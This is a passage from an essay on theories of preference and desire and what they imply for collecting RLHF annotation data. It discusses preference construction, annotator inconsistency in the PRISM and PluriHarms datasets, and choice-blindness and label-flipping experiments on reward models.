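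The two-step hypothesis therefore adds only that these collections of states make up a genuine variable. Solid, liquid and gas make up one, but "red solid or blue liquid" and "blue solid or red liquid" seem not to. If functionalists accept any collection, their hypothesis is only a claim about circumstances and choices, which a behaviourist can accept. If they require, say, that the states all lie in one region of the brain, they make an assumption about anatomy, and a large part of functionalism's appeal was that it avoided such assumptions.

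Clarke also worries about a milder possible restriction, that a genuine variable must be able, at least in principle, to take a different value. He infers that if a shopper has utilities for apples, some intervention could make her prefer 100 apples to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to none, none to 1, and 1 to 99. He doubts that anyone is so malleable. But the restriction requires only that a utility could have been different, which is much weaker than requiring that utilities could take every value in every combination.

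The main dilemma is more serious, at least for functionalists who define a preference only by its effects on choice. Functionalists who also include excitement and disappointment can answer it more easily. Clarke suspects that longer hypotheses also collapse in some cases, but expects exceptions. Even then, a hypothesis about Eve's feelings would collapse into claims about her choices, smiles, heart rate and reports, so there would still be a reason to collect data on more than her choices.

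### Desire as a disposition to act

Philosophers of mind have mostly asked about desire, not preference. A desire for tea isn't a ranking, though someone who prefers tea to coffee presumably has a stronger desire for tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. The main theories disagree about which of these tendencies constitute the desire and which merely accompany it.

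The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its crudest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This would imply that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Michael Smith's version avoids that result by defining Nora's desire for tea as a disposition to do whatever she *believes* is likely to get her tea. Robert Stalnaker proposed something similar, a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring the thing about if one's beliefs were true. Nora may walk to an empty cupboard, but she would have got her tea if she had been right about what was in it.

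Dennis Stampe described a case that is still a problem for the view that wanting something means being disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Some philosophers answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, as a heart's function is to pump blood, and that causing double faults isn't the function of the player's belief.

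Other critics say that a judgement of duty can move people to act without any desire. People also want things that no action of theirs could bring about, such as never to have been born, or for a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do. Defenders of the action theory tend to call these wishes rather than desires.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, a species of intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and beliefs, and a deep interest in the local weather, but they are built so that they can't act at all. A Weather Watcher may long for the sun to come out and be delighted when it does. If that makes sense, a desire can't simply be a disposition to act.

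The obvious reply is that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson's answer that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, Milligan says, a pile of the chemicals that make up his body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, if someone first arranged them into him. A paralysed person differs because he is already an agent and something is blocking his dispositions.

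Milligan adds a human case. A man has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is H2O. His best friend, who has no interest in the subject, wants him to be right, and so wants the substance to be H2O. The friend cannot change the chemistry of another planet. Milligan argues that the friendship makes this a serious want rather than a whim.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the story of the Weather Watchers refutes the action theory. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) discusses Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who hold that a desire is a disposition to act, and says they seem particularly bothered by this counterexample. A sceptic could still ask what makes a Weather Watcher's state a longing for sunshine and not just a vivid thought of it. Strawson needs to answer that. Even if he can, the story concerns what a desire has to be in any possible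 creature. Human beings do act, and their dispositions to act are good evidence of what they want.

People want many things that their choices can't affect. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about her mother's illness, only one of which is reassuring. She wants the reassuring answer to be *true*, but that is a want about her mother's health, and choosing an answer can't satisfy it. It may still lead her to pick the reassuring answer. The reward model would then learn to reassure people, though she may never have wanted reassurance for its own sake.

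### Feelings, reasons and rewards

Strawson ties desire to feeling. In the encyclopedia's formulation of the pleasure theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true and displeasure in its seeming false. Strawson argues that no state can be about anything without some link to consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire. The theory fits the Weather Watchers well. But many people would say that Nora enjoys her tea because she wanted it, and if the desire causes the pleasure, it can't consist in the pleasure. Roughley also thinks Strawson gives little argument for the special link between wanting and feeling. A related proposal connects desire with the pleasure of imagining something, so we can at least ask about a desire before anyone has satisfied it.

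Reported feelings reflect how an answer seems to someone when she is asked. If she rates a confident but false answer as soon as she finishes reading it, the rating records her enjoyment of it but not her annoyance when she finds out it was false.

Other theories link desire to value. The simplest says that to desire something is to believe it is good. David Lewis argued that this clashes with a standard version of decision theory, in which the strength of Nora's desire for tea is an average over the ways that getting tea might turn out. Learning that she will get tea doesn't change that average. So if the strength of her desire always equals her confidence that tea is good, learning that she will get tea can't change that confidence either. Suppose she thinks all four combinations of getting tea or not, and tea being good or not, are equally likely. Her confidence that tea is good is 1/2,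 and it would still be 1/2 if she learned that she was getting some. Then she rules out one combination, in which she gets no tea and tea isn't good. Her confidence rises to 2/3, but it would fall back to 1/2 if she learned that she was getting tea, which the theory and this decision theory together rule out. Defenders have reformulated the theory or questioned whether this decision theory captures desire properly.

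In what T. M. Scanlon calls the directed-attention sense, Nora desires tea if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention keeps going to what seem to be reasons for having it. This fits cravings and preoccupations well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that desire directs attention to other things too. A fan who wants Ohio State to win a football game will notice any news about the game, not just reasons for wanting a win. Theories that explain desire as representing something as good also have difficulty explaining the desires of rats, which appear to want to escape cats but probably don't represent anything as good.

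Timothy Schroeder looks to neuroscience instead. He argues that action, pleasure and some kinds of attention have a common cause in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, which drives a form of unconscious learning. On his theory, to desire tea is to use representations of tea to drive that learning. Carolyn Morillo had earlier drawn on much the same science to identify the reward system's activity with pleasure. Schroeder can respond with evidence that rats deprived of the system still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs produce pleasure without going through it. His theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way, which many people find hard to believe.

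The word "reward" can be confusing here because Schroeder is describing learning in the creature that has the desire, whereas in RLHF the language model learns from the score. Nobody records what the annotator learns. To apply Schroeder's theory to annotators, a developer would have to study what reinforces the annotators' behaviour, for example which kinds of answer lead them to ask similar questions again.

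### Interpreting the whole person

Donald Davidson, Lewis and Daniel Dennett all doubted, in different ways, that we can identify desires one at a time. An interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together, to make sense of as much as possible of what a person says and does. Davidson called this rule the principle of charity, and Dietrich and List use it to explain why we shouldn't call the dinner guest irrational when politeness accounts for his choices. Lewis saw decision theory as a tidied-up version of the platitudes about belief and desire, and took a desire to be whatever inner state fits those platitudes. Dennett emphasised that treating something as having beliefs and desires works well, as with the cat in the kitchen.

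This seems close to how people find out what their friends want. When the annotator picks a confident answer that is wrong, someone who knows that she checks facts for a living, and that a similar error annoyed her last week, will conclude that she wanted a true answer and didn't spot the mistake. The anonymous pairs in a typical training set give an interpreter almost no background information like this.

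The approach is weak in hard cases because the platitudes don't settle them. Clarke asks whether a man's state of mind counts as a belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism if nothing a medical expert told him would affect it, and plausible theories of belief disagree on the answer. Two interpreters could also make equally good sense of one person while assigning her different desires, and it isn't clear that either would be wrong.

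### Guala's middle position

All these theories make preferences "internal", but the word covers very different claims. Nora's disposition to choose tea is internal in that it rests on something inside her and is still there when she is asleep, but it is a disposition to choose tea because of the behaviour it would produce. Strawson means something she feels, while Schroeder means a process in her brain that she may never notice. So a behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can call preferences internal, someone who holds the action theory of desire can call them mental, and the two may disagree about very little.

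Guala, in *Preferences*, takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different cases, rather than behaviour or mental states. His example of the two men in the pizzeria illustrates why they aren't behaviour. He doesn't call them mental because their causes vary so much. Tony, for example, once got sick from a pepperoni pizza and has turned down pepperoni three times since. The first time he had a gut reaction, the second time he remembered the food poisoning and decided not to have pepperoni, and the third time he refused out of habit. In all three cases, it is correct to say that he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

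In Tony's case the causes are at least all psychological. But economists and biologists also apply choice theory to households, laboratory mice and hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when researchers give them electric shocks. Guala compares a car buyer with a hiring committee. The buyer is looking at three cars, X, Y and Z, and to save effort she always picks the one that wins on more of three features:

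- Comfort: X, then Y, then Z
- Speed: Z, then X, then Y
- Price: Y, then Z, then X

A buyer compares three products on three features and picks whichever of two products is better on more of them. If the products rank X, Y, Z on the first feature, Y, Z, X on the second, and Z, X, Y on the third, she picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Three committee members who rank three candidates in these orders and vote on each pair produce the same cycle, though no member reasons badly or takes a shortcut. Helping the buyer weigh the features against each other would remove her cycle, but removing the committee's would require a different voting rule.

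Functionalists can reply that committees have mental states too. Guala thinks this would be worth saying only if a single science explained the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and he doesn't expect one. This is partly a dispute about the word "mental", as he admits, but the committee example is a useful warning for anyone who pools annotators' choices. Three annotators who each rank three poems consistently could produce the same cycle. The Bradley-Terry model would then give all three poems equal scores and predict an even split on every pair, although each pair splits two to one. The annotators' psychology alone could not explain the cycle, which also depends on somebody having pooled their choices.

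### What data each theory asks for

A developer would have to collect different data depending on which of these theories defined what a reward model should learn.

| Theory | What a preference or desire is | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Action (Smith, Stalnaker) | A disposition to do what one believes will bring something about | Choices in varied situations, with a record of what the person believed |
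| Pleasure (Strawson) | A disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure | Reported feelings while reading, and satisfaction later, once the facts are in |
| Reasons (Scanlon) | Attention that keeps going to apparent reasons | Stated reasons, and what the person keeps coming back to |
| Reward learning (Schroeder) | Whatever drives a person's own reward-based learning | Learning signals, such as changes in behaviour after good and bad outcomes |
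| Interpretation (Davidson, Lewis, Dennett) | Part of the best overall account of a person | All of the above for the same person, with context |
| Total evaluation (Hausman) | A ranking by everything that matters to the choice | Choices and beliefs, plus rankings of outcomes the person can't choose |
| Varied dispositions (Guala) | A belief-dependent disposition, whatever causes it | Choices as costs and beliefs change, plus evidence about the cause in each case |

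The same data can be direct evidence on one theory and indirect evidence on another. If Eve says she wasn't disappointed to miss the Aerosmith song, her report is direct evidence about her desire on the pleasure theory. On the action theory, it matters only if it helps predict what she will do, and Clarke warns that this link is a conjecture that others may not accept. Brain scans would likewise be direct evidence on Schroeder's theory, but for a functionalist who thinks a preference's location in the brain doesn't matter, they help only if they predict something else.

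Data about a person's preference can also conflict for a single answer. A reader might pick a long, flattering reply to a question about her business plan, enjoy reading it, say she chose it because it was thorough, and say a month later that it hadn't helped. Ordinary comparison data contain only her pick.

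## The view that many preferences are formed by the question

The behavioural and mental-state views disagree about what a preference is, but on both, an annotator usually has one before she sees the question. On the construction view, she often forms it only when asked, using whatever the wording, the layout and the other options bring to mind, so a slightly different question might have led her to the opposite answer. Hardly anyone applies this to all preferences. A woman who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years already likes it before a waiter asks what she wants. The view is most plausible for choices that are unfamiliar or hard, and comparing two chatbot answers about a political dispute can be both.

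### One pair of bets, two rankings

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic evidence in 1971. They found that people may choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the bet they turned down, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

Suppose a woman can choose between two bets of that type. The safe bet gives a 90 per cent chance of £10, and the long shot gives a 20 per cent chance of £45, so each pays £9 on average. She picks the safe bet. She is then asked for the smallest sum she would take in place of each bet, and she says £8 for the safe bet and £12 for the long shot. By her own prices, she prefers the long shot to £10 in cash, and £10 in cash to the safe bet. But she chose the safe bet over the long shot, so no set of utilities for the two bets and the £10 can fit all her answers.

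The usual explanation is that the two tasks direct her attention to different things. When she chooses, she thinks mostly about how likely she is to win, but when she names a price in pounds, she thinks about the prize, which is also in pounds. She may start from £45 and come down, but not far enough. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises Slovic's 1995 conclusion that people build preferences on the spot from the considerations that seem relevant, rather than revealing complete rankings they already have.

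A defender of the mental-state view can say that the woman really prefers the safe bet and is bad at pricing. Someone else could say that she really prefers the long shot and chose too quickly. Each needs a reason to trust one method over the other, but both are ordinary ways of finding out what people want. A behaviourist can accurately record one pattern for choosing and another for pricing, but then the woman has no single preference between the two bets.

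Developers could run into the same problem. An annotator might pick poem A when she sees the goldfish poems side by side, but give poem B more points out of 100 when she scores them separately. A reward model trained on her comparisons would rank A higher, and one trained on her ratings would rank B higher.

### Answers from people without opinions

The woman in the bets example at least responds to real features of the bets. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described a more extreme case, in which people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to answer more or less at random, which suggested that they had no stable opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

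People give non-attitudes, or answers with no real opinion behind them, because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant, according to the survey researcher Jon Krosnick. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically shift the distribution of answers. Non-attitudes also fail to predict what people do or what they say about related issues. Well-informed people can give them too, since even an expert may have no opinion on a question she has never considered.

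But unstable answers can still reflect something stable about a person. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from those that come to mind. Suppose a voter has heard seven points in favour of a new road and three against it, and answers from whichever occurs to her first. If each point is equally likely to come to mind, she will support the road 70 per cent of the time. The balance of seven to three is a stable fact about her, even though her answers change from week to week.

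Ghafouri and colleagues regard an annotator who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts as having a weak preference, and think that training on it can be defensible. They object that the standard model treats annotators who have no view, or whose answers follow the wording or order of the options, in the same way. In their notation, an annotator's hidden preference between two answers can be 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means that she has none. The Bradley-Terry model has no equivalent of ∅. Its closest option is to give both answers the same score, which would also describe someone who had read them carefully and found them equally good.

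### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists assume instead that people have settled preferences, and that the wording of a question only distorts their choices. They try to work out what someone would have chosen without the distortion, and treat that as what she really prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a kind of mind that psychologists have given us no reason to believe in.

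Defenders of this view begin with an experiment on coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Each student gave only one valuation, so nobody contradicted herself. But the experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so the difference came from how they set up the question. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, though we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

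Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard on Joe, a cafeteria customer who chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it.

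SuperReasoner's choice could still depend on the display. However well he reasons, the facts about health and enjoyment may not settle which option he should choose. If they don't, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front, he can choose it without making a mistake. Removing all of Joe's limitations therefore might not reveal a settled preference between cake and fruit.

If a perfectly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and it would be odd to say that Joe had this ranking all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an "inner rational agent", who always knows what it wants but is trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Economists use psychology to explain the errors but don't explain the agent's perfect rationality.

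An economist might identify the agent with System 2, the slow, reflective part of thinking, and the shell with System 1, the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues answer that System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 has difficulty. We therefore have no reason to expect System 2 to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

Reflection can make a person's choices more consistent. Leonard Savage once broke his own axioms for choice under uncertainty. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Under his axioms, both choices depended on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided he wouldn't, reversed his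 second preference and said he had corrected an error.

Savage asked himself a third question and let the answer overrule one of his first two answers. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they deny that this series of reflections had to lead to the one correct answer. Savage may equally well have been forming a preference.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the price formulas confused her, we can safely assume she would rather have paid less. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but no objective ranking exists for apples and Mars bars, or for most pairs of poems.

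Hausman, who has defended purification, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He separates three criticisms and questions each: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying them. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues argue that his reply, too, tacitly assumes an inner rational agent.

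*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) offers a different defence, based on a distinction between procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) and structural rationality (roughly, whether her attitudes fit together). Beck argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without an inner agent. The electricity customer illustrates how this might work. She wants the cheaper tariff but has picked the more expensive one, and we can point out that her choice doesn't fit her aim without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

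This reply seems right when the other things a person wants determine which attitude should change. It is less helpful with the mugs, because if one student gave both valuations, coherence would require her to change at least one of them but would not determine which.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation, for people who have to act on inconsistent choices. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient may have to adjust the patient's conflicting survey answers to fit a model, but she needn't claim that the patient actually held the adjusted preferences. Developers can think of their corrections in the same way. Averaging out the effect of a poem's position on the screen, for example, may leave two poems with equal scores. That is sensible engineering, but it doesn't show that the annotator had considered the poems and found them equally good.

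### Similar prompts in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two public datasets of annotators' ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

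| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates can overstate inconsistency because the paired prompts are similar but not identical. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered just three of those pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the other asks for several days of abuse with details of the injuries. An annotator who rates the second prompt 20 points higher has noticed a real difference, but her ratings still count towards the 35.7 per cent. By the researchers' later classification, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations are of this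 kind. They classed only 78 of the 673, or 11.6 per cent, as strongly inconsistent.

PRISM has a similar problem. In 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the prompts were identical, but in 70 of those the chatbot's answers were not. An annotator who gives different scores to different answers may be rating them correctly. A robustness check with a much wider pool of PRISM pairs found 54.9 per cent of them inconsistent, closer to the median annotator's rate in the table. That figure barely changed when the researchers varied how similar the prompts had to be, from loosely related to identical. If people had fairly stable views of the same content, closer matches should have produced closer scores. Either the scores are close to random or, more probably, the method is missing differences between the answers.

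The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 16.7 per cent of 281 observations, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms. She gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

For the reactor prompts, the second wording lowered the mean rating from 79.6 to 64.7. In another pair of prompts, two people with a professional interest in security ask how to find weaknesses in an app. There, 22.2 per cent of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the individual shifts largely cancelled out, leaving means of 48.2 and 49.3. With enough annotators, a reward model could average away shifts that cancel out, but it would learn an overall shift like the one in the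 reactor ratings.

One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and others could disagree. An annotator who knows little about reactors might think "maximise power output" is an ordinary engineering aim. That annotator may have had a stable view about sabotage but failed to recognise the second request as sabotage.

### The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues then restricted the PRISM data to cases where the same person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. This left 44 inconsistent cases, with an average gap of 35 points. In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same annotator gave this exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100.

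The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases): there was no plausible basis for a preference, as with the greeting.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases): there were several reasonable ways to judge the answer. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could call balanced or evasive.
- Measurement artefacts (4 cases): the annotator seemed confused or hadn't read the answer. One chatbot merely repeated the user's question and got scores of 47 and 1.
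- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case): an annotator gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

The 44 cases include only people who changed their scores by at least 15 points, so they don't show that more than half of all annotators' ratings reflect no existing preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that we can't work out how common any category is among all ratings without knowing how many people gave the same score again. Each case is also a pair of scores, so the greeting alone could account for three of them.

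The researchers assigned the categories by judging the content, without asking the annotators what they had been thinking. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that a preference about such content would be implausible, so the result follows largely from the criteria.

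Even the greeting scores have other possible explanations. The annotator might have given the reply 100 because nothing was wrong with it, 50 because it was ordinary, and 10 because it was useless to her. That would mean either that her preference was constructed or that she didn't know what the scale was for. But the scores do show that none of them alone is a good measure of what she thought of the reply.

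### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This claim has the most direct consequences for developers. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. The measure doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt.

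A high ratio can also reflect careful judgement. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, from harmless to appalling. One annotator rates all five at 90 because she considers the whole subject dangerous. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second's ratings vary more within the theme, which raises her ratio, yet she might give the same ratings a month later.

Annotators with low ratios rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. The difference could also arise because strict people tend to condemn whole themes while lenient people distinguish between prompts. In that case, the filter removes one side of a disagreement about values.

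The size of the effect is unclear too. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from people with low ratios instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from people with high ratios. If the 18.6 per cent refers to the 17 prompts, there were about 91 prompts. If it refers to all 28 flips, there were about 150, and removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11 per cent. Some close verdicts would also flip between any two random draws of five people, so we should know how often that happens before blaming inconsistency. As the researchers say, it is an open question whether the filter would lead to a better reward model.

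### Swapping the annotator's choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a more dramatic test. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had earlier asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other one. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps as they happened, and explained in detail why they had picked a face they had turned down, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

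Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset Anthropic had released. After many of the choices, a new page displayed the selected answer and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the person had selected it. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps in their justifications, so 91 per cent went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four.

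One participant picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. She praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Someone who misses the swap may still have had a preference to begin with, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. To notice the swap, she had to remember what she had picked, and the page showed neither the pair nor a label such as "A" or "B". Both answers also dealt with the same question, often in similar words. Someone can prefer one of two hotel rooms for good reasons and, a minute later, fail to spot that a photograph shows the other one, because she has forgotten which room she picked.

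Wu's analysis of the justifications offers some support for the memory explanation. AI raters, with some manual checking, traced the content of each justification to one of the two answers.

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| A report that the answer was the wrong one | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer she had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer on the page | 21.0% |
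| Only general praise, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people looking at the other answer gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They seem to have remembered why they chose it and not to have read the page closely, so it would be strange to say that they had no preference. The 21 per cent who praised the answer in front of them are more likely to have had none, but they may just have been polite. They were asked what was good about that answer, and a rejected answer can have good points.

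Some participants also seem to have noticed more than they reported. When answers to a questionnaire at the end are included, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people described them afterwards though they had not objected to any at the time.

Wu ran a related test on fifteen AI models, telling each one that it had picked the answer it had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected this when their earlier choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When the reasoning was removed and only the choice remained, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claims rose from 1.5 per cent to 51.7 per cent. People may work differently, but this illustrates that a failure to notice can depend on what record of the choice is available.

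A better test of whether people had a preference would be to show them the original pair again a week later, without mentioning the earlier choice. If they mostly pick what they picked before the swap, they had a preference but remembered the text poorly. If they split evenly, the first choice was probably close to a guess. If they now favour the answer they were tricked into defending, the experiment has shaped their preference. Earlier studies that Wu cites found this last effect. Swapping faces affected people's later choices between them, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. These findings are some of the best evidence for the construction view, though they show that a question can change a preference, not that people had none before.

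### Flipped labels

The 91 per cent doesn't measure errors in training data, because participants had already made their choices when the page showed them the wrong answer, and ordinary annotation platforms don't swap answers. To test how unreliable choices would affect a reward model, Wu ran a separate experiment without participants. Wu took about 160,000 existing comparisons, reversed a random share of them, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result.

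Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Halving the larger model's gap took 33 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

The goldfish poems show why. If 75 per cent of choices favour A and a computer reverses 30 per cent of them at random, A's share becomes 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 per cent. The fitted gap shrinks from 1.10 to ln 1.5, or about 0.41, but A is still ahead. Random reversals make the model less confident, but they don't change its ranking until they reach 50 per cent of choices, when the gap disappears. Wu confirmed that a model trained on data with half the choices reversed was no better than chance at picking good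 answers from batches of up to 64. But the scores of its picks still rose with batch size, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the model was working.

Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs that had been hardest to tell apart did much more damage than reversing the easiest 30 per cent. This matters because one would expect people to construct a preference on the spot when the choice is close. But an annotator who guesses on a close call gets it "wrong" only half the time, whereas the computer reversed every one of those pairs. The result would apply more directly to annotators whom the wording or layout reliably pushes the wrong way. Neither experiment measured how many real labels are unstable.

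### How to tell the explanations apart

The simplest alternative to the construction view is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. This is evidence against general carelessness, but people can pay attention to easy items and still skim difficult ones. More time and a bonus for careful work should reduce the inconsistencies caused by skimming. These changes should make little difference to an annotator who has no view about a greeting, and one who responds to the wording should still do so.

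A weak preference is harder to distinguish from no preference. Suppose 100 annotators compare the goldfish poems twice, and 70 give the same answer both times. Perhaps 40 have firm preferences and the other 60 guess, with 30 of those repeating their answer by chance. Or perhaps all 100 have a weak preference and pick their favourite about 82 per cent of the time, which would also produce about 70 matching answers (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). Asking a third time doesn't help, because in both cases about 55 people would give the same answer all three times.

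Asking a fourth time does help to distinguish guesses from weak preferences. Of the 30 people who changed their answer between the first and second rounds, about 15 (half) should give matching answers in the third and fourth rounds if they are guessing, and about 21 (70 per cent) if they have weak preferences. With 30 people the difference could be due to chance, so the test needs more people, and they mustn't remember their earlier answers. But it relies on what the annotators do rather than on a judgement about whether a greeting could inspire a preference.

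Repeating some items is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that if five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They recommend leaving at least 20 other items between the two ratings. The estimate covers only one repetition, so the four-round test would cost more, but a developer could run that test on a small sample.

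A third possibility is that people have stable preferences and developers only need a better model of the noise in their answers. Such a model could give each annotator a precision and each item a difficulty, or include a term for the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues object that noise should be symmetric, whereas their inconsistent annotators were more lenient. This objection is weak because a model can easily include a leniency term for each annotator. Their better argument is that a missing preference, a dependence on wording and a misread question call for different remedies. A developer should drop an answer that reflects no preference, but rewrite a question that people misread.

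Researchers can test a richer model by fitting it to answers under some wordings and orders and checking its predictions for others. A model that predicts these well has captured how people respond, but it may not have found a single preference behind the answers. For example, a model with a term for buying and selling could predict both $3.12 and $7.12 for the coffee mug, and somebody would still have to decide which to use as the mug's value.

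None of these tests would detect annotators who understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may have stable preferences and answer consistently, but a reward model trained on both would average answers to two different questions. To discover this, the developer would have to ask the annotators what they thought "helpful" meant.

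## How children come to understand what others want

A developer who treats annotators' clicks as evidence of what the annotators want is interpreting other people's choices, a skill everyone starts learning as a small child. Experiments on how children learn it can show how people interpret choices, but not what preferences are. For example, toddlers could be wrong if they think of a want as an inner state, and adults may have inner wants even if infants predict their actions from the adults' habits alone.

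Defenders of the mental-state view often start from everyday explanations, such as that Franz went to Starbucks because he wanted a cappuccino. The experiments help show whether people need the idea of an inner want to understand each other, or can understand a lot without it. They also show what a child has to use, beyond the choice itself, to work out what someone else would like.

### Four accounts of what a child understands

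Suppose a toddler sees her father reach past a bowl of broccoli for a cracker. Psychologists have proposed at least four accounts of how she makes sense of this.

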